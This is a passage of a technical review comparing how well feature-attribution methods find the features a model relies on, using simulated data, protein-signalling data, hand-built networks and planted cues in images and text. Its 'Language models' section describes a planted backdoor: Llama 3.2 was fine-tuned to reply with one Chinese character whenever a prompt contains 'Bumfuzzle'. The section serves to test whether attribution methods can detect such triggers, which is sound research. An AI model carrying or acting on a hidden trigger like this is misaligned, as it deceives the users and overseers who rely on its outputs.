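- **RING+XOR** has four relevant features. A case is positive if it meets either condition.
- **RING+XOR+SUM** adds two features and a third way of being positive, which is to have a high noisy sum of the two.
- **DAG** comes from a causal graph in which seven features are causes of the outcome. Another 74 are correlated with it only through common causes.

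The main score is the share of the $p$ relevant features that a method places in its top $p$. Precision and recall are equal here because both lists have the same length. For the first four data sets, Passemiers and colleagues averaged this score over total feature counts from $p$ to 2,048. Including $p$ raises every method's average slightly, because any ranking scores 100% when all the features are relevant. The chance levels in the table include this effect because they are calculated from the same feature counts.

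| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM | DAG (causes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 18% | 18% | 20% | 25% | – |
| Random forest | 100% | 55% | 89% | 85% | 21% |
| TreeSHAP | 100% | 40% | 82% | 78% | 29% |
| mRMR | 100% | 11% | 82% | 75% | 17% |
| Mutual information | 93% | 18% | 40% | 41% | 14% |
| LassoNet | 35% | 82% | 45% | 64% | 14% |
| Integrated gradients | 30% | 57% | 34% | 54% | 14% |
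| Feature permutation | 30% | 58% | 33% | 53% | 12% |
| DeepPINK | 21% | 34% | 21% | 48% | 14% |
| Concrete autoencoder | 20% | 23% | 19% | 26% | 2% |
| FSNet | 21% | 18% | 21% | 25% | 0% |

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for the random forest. mRMR looks for features that are informative about the outcome but not about each other. LassoNet and the methods in the last four rows all use neural networks, and DeepPINK combines a network with knockoffs.

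The random forest found both RING features even among 2,048. FSNet and the concrete autoencoder, which were designed to select features, barely beat chance on any of the first four data sets. LassoNet did best on XOR, where it ranked both relevant features highest with up to 512 features in total. Mutual information, which is computed for one feature at a time, scored exactly at chance on XOR.

The forest does poorly on XOR because its trees split on one feature at a time, choosing the split that best separates the classes. Splitting on either XOR feature leaves both halves evenly mixed, so that feature scores no better than noise. The benefit appears only after a second split on the other feature, whereas on RING a single split already helps.

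Integrated gradients and the other methods that explain a trained network gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the network was the problem. On RING, its predictions were close to chance when there were more than 32 features. Passemiers and colleagues also showed that, given 64 features of pure noise, the network could memorise the classes of all 1,000 cases. An accurate list of the features such a network uses would be mostly noise. After a 12-hour automated search for better settings, the network's prediction AUC was still only 0.57 on RING and 0.58 on XOR. The low scores therefore apply to the network and ranking method together, so they are weak evidence against gradient-based rankings of a network that predicts well.

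The DAG data set is the only one of the five that separates causes from other correlated features, and every method did poorly on it. TreeSHAP did best, ranking two of the seven causes in its top seven and three in its top 14. Most methods had one in their top seven. Passemiers and colleagues conclude that no method was significantly better than the others at telling causes from indirect correlations. A random forest that scores 100% on RING can evidently find a signal in noise, but this does not help it reject a feature that shares a common cause with the outcome.

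They also used 11 real data sets. The relevant features were unknown, so they trained a random forest on each method's selection and measured how well it predicted. The random forest's own selections had the best average rank, and mRMR was third from last, although it did well on most of the artificial data. This comparison is not neutral, because a forest may favour features that forests can use. The differences between methods were also very small on six of the data sets.

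### The protein-signalling data

Tests on real systems with known causes are rare, and one data set from 2005 is still a standard. In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, Sachs, Perez and colleagues measured 11 signalling molecules, most of them proteins, in thousands of individual human immune cells. They used chemicals to activate or block particular molecules in some batches of cells, to help determine the direction of influence.

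In August 2026, Gupta and De tested a method on these data that ranks pairs of a possible driver and an outcome by averaging the scores of up to eleven other methods, from partial correlation to causal forests. They used only the 853 cells that had received no targeted intervention and scored the ranking against a consensus graph with 17 arrows, 16 of which fell within the pairs they considered. The top five pairs were all correct, as were seven of the top ten. NOTEARS, a program that learns a linear causal graph, also got all of its top five right, and eight of its top ten.

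Eleven molecules form 110 ordered pairs, and 17 of these are arrows, so a random pair would be correct 15% of the time. Deciding in advance which molecules can be drivers and which can be outcomes raises this chance level, because it removes many wrong pairs and almost no right ones. If it halved the number of pairs and removed one arrow, for example, the chance level would be 16/55, or 29%. Even then, five correct pairs out of five would be very unlikely by luck.

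The consensus graph is only partly reliable. Some arrows have strong independent support. The influence of Raf on Mek is textbook biology, and Sachs and colleagues confirmed the influence of Erk on Akt in a separate experiment, where suppressing Erk reduced active Akt. Both pairs were in Gupta and De's top five. But Sachs and colleagues inferred the 17-arrow graph from their own experiment, and they listed three accepted connections that it missed. Other researchers have scored methods against a version with 20 arrows. The graph also has no cycles, although cell signalling involves a great deal of feedback. Gupta and De give this mismatch as one reason their precision fell further down the list.

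A method that got the direction between Raf and Mek wrong would have a real problem. The difference between seven and eight correct pairs out of ten matters less, because it is only one pair and the versions of the graph themselves differ by three arrows.

The published networks avoid this uncertainty. On five of the six, Gupta and De's top five pairs were all correct, and on the sixth, a weather-forecasting network, three of the five were. However, they acknowledge that they used the true graph to decide which variables counted as drivers and which as outcomes. This gave their method part of the answer. In the clinic example, knowing in advance that the test reading could not be a driver of severity would remove the hardest part of the problem, because plain correlation would then rank exposure first.

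### How simulators flatter a method

A test is easy when its features are independent, as the loan data show, or when it leaves out effects of the outcome, as in the 100-feature simulation used to test RATE. Researchers can correct both problems with a more varied graph. Other regularities are harder to notice because they come from how the generator chooses its equations and noise.

A method that assumes linear effects will do well if the simulator produces only linear effects. Gupta and De compared NOTEARS with their pooled method, using an F1 score for the top ten pairs. NOTEARS scored higher with linear effects and hidden common causes (0.82 to 0.73), but lower with nonlinear effects (0.42 to 0.74). A researcher who ran only one of these tests would come to the wrong conclusion about which method does better on the other. On their main linear scenario, the top ten pairs from lasso, a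 standard penalised regression, were all true in all 20 runs, so no method could improve on lasso's top ten there.

Variances can reveal the causal order too. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed this in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* and called the pattern varsortability. In the test-reading example, exposure has variance 1, severity 2 and the test reading 3, because each step adds noise to what came before. A program that only sorted the variables by variance would put them in the correct causal order without learning anything about the disease. It could fail if the clinic recorded severity on a different scale. Variances in real data depend on units, so a method that exploits them in simulations may lose its advantage in practice.

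Rescaling every variable to variance 1 after the simulation removes this clue, but correlations still get stronger in the direction of the arrows. The correlation is 0.71 between exposure and severity and 0.82 between severity and the reading. This increase occurs because noise accumulates along the chain, so the noise added at each step is smaller relative to what the variable inherits. A program could use the increase to guess the order, but the guess would depend on how the generator simulates data, not on causal evidence, because the reversed version of the example, in which severity influences exposure, has exactly the same correlations.

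Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2025), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, proposed rescaling each variable as soon as the simulator has generated it, before it influences anything else. In the example, the equations would become

$$Y = \frac{C + E}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad S = \frac{Y + D}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Every variable now has variance 1, and both correlations are 0.71, so neither clue remains. However, Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) found in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* that this procedure can reverse the second pattern in graphs with many arrows, making variables early in the causal order more predictable than later ones. They proposed a different way of drawing the coefficients.

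Gupta and De respond mainly by varying the test data. Their generator can produce linear, nonlinear, delayed and mixed effects, as well as hidden common causes. They also built a test in which revenue equals price times volume by definition. The price-revenue and volume-revenue pairs rose to the top of the ranking, and until the researchers excluded them, only one of the top three pairs counted as correct. Whether these two pairs are errors depends on how the answer key defines a cause. Under the usual definition of an intervention, price is a cause of revenue, because raising the price while the volume stays the same changes revenue, although the formula already shows this without any data.

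In another test, they generated six outcomes from pure noise, so that nothing caused them, and ranked 95 possible drivers for each. The top driver of each outcome still had an average score of 0.40 out of 1, the threshold for what they call moderate agreement between methods. Several of the pooled methods divide their scores by the highest score for that outcome, so one feature always looks important, even when none is. Neither the loan data nor the benchmark by Passemiers and colleagues scores rankings on data where no feature matters.

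## What a trained model relies on

Those tests scored rankings against the causes of an outcome, but an auditor usually needs to know which features the trained model relies on. Researchers often treat good results on simulated causes as evidence that a method can identify those features too.

### Defining reliance

Reliance, as defined at the start, means that editing one feature alone can change the model's output. Raskutti and colleagues measure this by the largest change that any such edit can produce:

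$$R_j(f) = \sup_{x_{-j} = x'_{-j}} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

The inputs $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $j$. $R_j$ is zero exactly when the model ignores the feature, but when it is above zero, its size is less useful for comparing features. If the clinic's readings and drifts have no upper limit, $R_j$ is infinite for both features under the model $S - D$. To compare features, an analyst has to average over some chosen set of edits, as permutation importance does with shuffled values.

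The definition applies to one fixed model. Refitting without a feature instead measures how much accuracy depends on having that feature. This can make a correct score look wrong, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, and a second model, trained without $x_1$, reaches the same accuracy by using $x_2$. Because accuracy did not drop, $x_1$ appears unimportant, although the original model used nothing else.

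Analysts must also decide whether to allow edits that create impossible inputs. With the duplicated drift log, for example, the models $S - D_1$, $S - D_2$ and $S - 3D_1 + 2D_2$ agree for every real patient. Raising $D_1$ alone by 1 changes their outputs by −1, 0 and −3. Raising both logs by 1, the only realistic edit, changes all three outputs by −1. The difference matters if the logs might disagree. If one logger breaks, inputs that were impossible start to occur, and the three models make different errors. $R_j$ covers every input that a model accepts, so it distinguishes these models.

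### From simulated causes to reliance

The usual argument from simulations to reliance has three premises:

1. The method ranks the known causes highest in simulated data.
2. The model trained on those data used the causes.
3. The method will be as accurate on a real model.

The conclusion is that the method's ranking shows what the real model relies on.

Tests on simulated data often give sound evidence that a method finds the simulated causes, although some, such as the loan data, are too easy to mean much. Assuming that the model used those causes is less safe, because the researcher knows only how the data arose. For example, the clinic's model $S - D$ ignores exposure, which is the true cause. A perfectly faithful ranking for this model has an AUC of only 1/6, as calculated earlier. A ranking with exposure first would score 1 but misdescribe the model, so a researcher who chose between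 methods by this score would discard the faithful one.

One reply is that the assumption is safe if the model is accurate and the features are independent. This can be made exact. Suppose the outcome is $g(X)$ plus noise, where $g$ contains only the causes. Let $V_j(f)$ be the average variance of the model's output when feature $j$ varies and the others stay fixed, which is the quantity that Paananen and colleagues' VAR method estimates. If the model's mean squared error exceeds that of $g$ by $\epsilon$, then

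$$\left|\sqrt{V_j(f)} - \sqrt{V_j(g)}\right| \le \sqrt{\epsilon}$$

For an irrelevant feature, $V_j(g)$ is zero, so an accurate model can depend on it only slightly. The model must also depend on each cause about as much as the outcome does. In the loan data with a numerical score, income typically contributes 1.12 to the score. If a network's $\epsilon$ is 0.01, income must contribute between 1.02 and 1.22 to the network's output, while postcode can contribute at most 0.1. A faithful ranking of that network would put the causes first, so if a method ranked them otherwise, the error would be in the method.

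If the features are dependent, an accurate model can rely on them in more ways. The bound still holds, but it covers only realistic variation, so it can't distinguish between the three models with duplicated drift logs. An effect of the outcome can also replace all of the causes, as the test reading does. If the model is inaccurate, like the network in the RING test, the bound is too loose to be useful.

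A method's accuracy in a simulation alone also gives little reason to expect it to be accurate on a real model, which may be larger, have more closely related features and respond differently to edited inputs. Some researchers have therefore built or trained models so that they know which features the models rely on.

### Networks with known behaviour

Explanations of a trained network are hard to score because nobody set its weights by hand. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoided this problem with a fully synthetic setting, but acknowledged that such settings may seem primitive compared with real data and the networks trained on it. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network has one known behaviour. They named the benchmark after unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time.

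| Unit | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results |
| Conflict | Lets a yes-or-no feature cancel the effect of a continuous one |
| Interaction | Lets a yes-or-no feature switch the weight of a continuous one |
| Meaningful zero | Changes the output by a multiplier when a certain feature is 0 |
| Shattered gradient | Has gradients that jump after tiny changes in the input |
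| Uncertainty | Adds some features equally to every class's score, so that they have no effect on the predicted probabilities |
| AND, OR | Computes a logical function of true-or-false features |

For most units, the correct score is the change in output when a feature goes from its actual value to a reference value, usually 0. Lee and colleagues measured each method's mean squared error from the correct scores on 1,000 cases, and repeated the experiment five times. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives some of the average errors, which are for hand-built networks unless noted otherwise.

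| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Conflict, trained network | Interaction | Meaningful zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
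| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.000 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for an input with its activity for a reference input. The last two methods estimate Shapley values, one by regression and the other by adding features in random orders.

Every method was accurate on the weighted sum, but the other results depend partly on how the answer key divides credit. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the output and a second feature cancels it. The conflict key gives them 2 and −2. The hand-built network's gradient is zero here, so gradient-based methods miss both features. Exact Shapley values would be 1 and −1.

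Suppose a continuous feature has a weight of 1, which rises to 3 when a switch is on. When both features equal 1, the output is 3. The interaction key assigns 3 to the continuous feature and 0 to the switch, although turning off the switch would lower the output to 1. The exact Shapley values would be 2 for the continuous feature and 1 for the switch. The three methods with perfect scores on this unit therefore matched a key that leaves out a feature the network relies on. The two keys differ because they reset the features in opposite orders. A Shapley value averages over both orders, so it cannot match either key.

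Another problem with the meaningful-zero unit is that it doesn't test the situation that motivated it. Lee and colleagues give the example of heart rate, where a value of 0 is highly informative and a good method should give it a nonzero score. But the key measures changes from a reference value of 0, so its correct score for a feature with a value of 0 is always 0.

KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, so KernelSHAP's large errors need a different explanation. Lee and colleagues point to its linear approximation. But with enough samples, the coefficients of that approximation equal the Shapley values even for a nonlinear model, so too few samples seems a more likely cause.

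Checking scores against known answers also exposed a software fault. Captum, a popular library for computing such scores, applied a normalisation step at the wrong layer, which gave DeepLIFT an error of 62.9 on the uncertainty unit. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. Without known answers, a user could easily have mistaken the faulty scores for a property of the model.

Shapley value sampling was clearly the best method on the hand-built conflict network, but DeepLIFT and integrated gradients did slightly better on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the conflict over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish. The trained networks also made prediction errors, so some apparent errors in the relevance scores may accurately describe what the networks learned.

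### Planted cues in images

An engineer checking a trained model for shortcuts does not know what the model learned. Researchers imitate this situation by planting a cue in the training data and checking whether the relevance scores reveal it.

Even when a cue predicts the label perfectly, a model might use something else. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier dataset in which every dog and every bird had a telltale background. They found that a model could be highly accurate using either the animals or the backgrounds alone, so nobody could tell which of the two a model had used. To avoid this problem, they first reassign the labels at random. If each label has a 50% chance of flipping, nothing in the original image predicts it. They then add a watermark to every image with a positive label. A model that is right 95% of the time must have used the watermark.

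They trained 100 networks in this way on pairs of similar bird species, with five kinds of cue: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, and shifts in brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all of a method's total score should fall inside the altered region. None of the five methods, which included gradients, LIME and SHAP, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, but when the altered region covered 40% of the image, it placed an average of only 69% of its score there, compared with the 40% expected from a random map. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence, so they could mislead a user about the reason for a negative prediction.

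Zhou and colleagues also tested text models on beer reviews. They assigned random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were random, the model could reach its 97% accuracy only by using the articles. Many people read a model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its internal summary of the text, as importance scores. In one run, articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone, did better. Most of them selected the articles almost perfectly, but when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, they sometimes selected those too.

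In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where the user does not know the spurious cue. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with that cue. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10%.

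The methods could highlight a visible tag when the researchers knew to look for it, but they also highlighted tags that the model ignored. For the dog photographs, the similarity (where 1 means identical) between gradient maps and a map of the tag alone was 0.71 for spurious models and 0.76 for normal ones. A user could not have told from a highlighted tag which kind of model it was. The methods did poorly on blurred backgrounds even when the researchers knew about the blur.

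Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who did not know about the spurious cue, the median rating for models that relied on it was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three types of explanation. The explanations raised doubts but did not lead these participants to reject the models. The only group that clearly rejected them, with a median rating of 2, knew about possible cues and saw an explanation that tested human-defined concepts, including the cue itself.

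Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that explanations may contain information about a cue even when people fail to notice it. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks for each of three cues, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using their explanations. On new networks, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise when given only heatmaps of pixel scores. Rankings of influential training images gave higher accuracy for all three cues.

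They also criticise the similarity measure used by Adebayo and colleagues. In one check, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, compared with 1 for ideal heatmaps, which is a good reason to distrust small differences in that measure. But the classifier does not solve the engineer's problem, because training it required many networks that relied on the cue it was meant to detect.

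*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the strength of a cue by changing the share of dog training images that contained a patch. As that share rose, the network became worse at recognising ships with the same patch, and more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the patch. This shows that a method can track increasing reliance on a visible cue, but the researchers already knew where the cue was.

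### Language models

Lee and colleagues' benchmark includes a planted cue for language models. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". They made two versions, and both always responded to the trigger. The first solved 50.8% of a set of school maths problems, about as many as the original model. The second, which they trained more aggressively to respond to the trigger, solved only 8%.

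In the answer key, all the credit goes to the trigger word. The table shows how closely each method matched the key, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods ranked in the same order on both versions. Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients did worst because it averages over a path between two inputs, and there is nothing halfway between two words.

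The low scores for the first version are probably not all errors. Feature ablation removes one piece of the prompt at a time and records the change in output, which is close to the definition of reliance. If it assigned most of the relevance to other words, removing those words must also have changed the output. A model can need a trigger and still be sensitive to the rest of the prompt. The key therefore seems to describe the second version well and the first version badly, even though the researchers trained both.

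*UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers for shortcuts without using importance scores, by looking at cases where a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. For example, a classifier of film reviews might treat the word "masterpiece" as proof of a positive review. If it labels 60 of 200 negative reviews containing the word as positive, but only 20 of 200 negative reviews without it, the difference is about five standard errors and the screen flags the word. Negative reviews containing "masterpiece" may also contain other praise, so this is only indirect evidence that the classifier relies on the word. *UNMASK* uses the screen to decide which cues to investigate further with edited texts.

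### An impossibility result

Some failures of importance scores have a mathematical explanation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who sees a feature's score for one case and wants to know how the model would respond if that feature changed a little. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline inputs:

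$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem also assumes that some baseline values of the feature lie outside the small range that interests the user. It further assumes that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside that range with suitable straight-line pieces outside it, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

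A model with a single feature shows why the result holds. Let the feature's value be 2 and the baseline be 0, and compare three models:

$$f_1(t) = t, \qquad f_2(t) = \min(2t,\, 2), \qquad f_3(t) = \min(3t,\, 4 - t)$$

All three functions output 2 at $t = 2$ and 0 at the baseline, so completeness requires a score of 2 for each. But if the feature rises to 2.5, the output of $f_1$ rises to 2.5, that of $f_2$ stays at 2, and that of $f_3$ falls to 1.5. The score reflects the whole change in output between the baseline and the case, so it can't show how the output changes near the case.

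Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses only the score to choose between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let its specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity the same for the second. For every such test,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class. SHAP scores do identify the slope for linear models, and the theorem does not mean that SHAP is wrong about half of all real models.

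If a model ignores a feature everywhere, integrated gradients gives that feature a score of exactly zero, as does SHAP under the independence approximation. An exact nonzero score therefore proves that the model relies on the feature for some input, and the theorem does not undermine this inference. A zero score in one case proves much less, because effects can cancel.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets, then moved each feature up and down by 10% of its range and recorded the true response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, at predicting the direction of the response and at identifying features with an unusually large effect. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

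SHAP scores explain why this case's output differs from the average, and in the example a score of 2 does this correctly for all three models. But that explanation doesn't help people who use the scores to decide which way to change a feature.

Direct queries escape the theorem because they use the model's outputs near the case, whereas the theorem applies only to tests that see nothing but the score. Suppose the model's slope never exceeds $L$, the feature may change by up to $\delta$, and the smallest change in output that matters is $\epsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that tries $n$ random values of the feature. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a change that matters with probability

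$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If $L$ is 1, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries detect the change 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that must change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a small watermark, the test takes roughly 20,000.

The analyst must also know what to edit. Trying every feature in a table of 20 is practical, but nobody can list every artefact that might appear in an X-ray. Editing one feature at a time can also miss features the model relies on. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is on. When both are on, turning off either one does not change the output, so the analyst has to turn off both or try a case in which only one is on.

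*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally accurate models disagree about correlated features, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across them and order every pair of features.

### Two kinds of Shapley value

Of the two ways of computing Shapley values described at the start, marginal SHAP uses the independence approximation, which breaks the dependence between features, and conditional SHAP uses the exact conditional expectations, which preserve it. For the earlier patient, with an exposure of 1, a reading of 0.5 and a drift of −1.5, exposure scores zero under marginal SHAP and 0.57 under conditional SHAP.

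The table shows where the 0.57 comes from. The unrelated variable changes none of these figures, so it can be left out.

| Features already known | Expected output | Expected output once exposure is known | Gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Reading | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1/6 |
| Drift | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Reading and drift | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |

Knowing the exposure helps an observer predict the output of $S - D$ until the observer knows both the reading and the drift. Under marginal SHAP, every gain from adding exposure is zero because exposure does not appear in the formula.

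Critics of conditional SHAP regard it as an error to credit a feature that the model ignores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two 2020 papers, by Merrick and Taly and by Janzing and colleagues, which show that conditional SHAP can give large scores to completely irrelevant features. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode and ignores race, and the two are correlated. Conditional SHAP would generally give race a nonzero score, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

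The case for conditional SHAP is that marginal SHAP depends on how the model treats inputs that may never occur. Conditional SHAP gives the models $S - D_1$ and $S - 3D_1 + 2D_2$ the same scores, but marginal SHAP ranks the test reading first on average for the first model and behind both logs for the second. Someone who cares only about the model's outputs for real patients may see no reason for the rankings to differ. A dishonest developer could exploit marginal SHAP by training a model to give innocuous outputs on unrealistic inputs. Conditional SHAP is also closer to Lundberg and Lee's original definition.

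Comparing the lender's average predictions for each racial group would show that the predictions carry information about race through postcode. An auditor might want the model to have a score for race for the same purpose, but the score is less direct evidence and can suggest that the model takes race as an input.

Marginal SHAP is the better choice for measuring reliance because it always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores. Its use of unrealistic inputs is hard to avoid, because when two features are always equal, only an impossible input can show which one the model uses. Conditional SHAP measures what a feature reveals about the output, so the credit it gives to exposure is not evidence that exposure is a cause. In the reversed example, where severity influences exposure, this patient's exposure would still score 0.57 even though it would have no effect on the disease.
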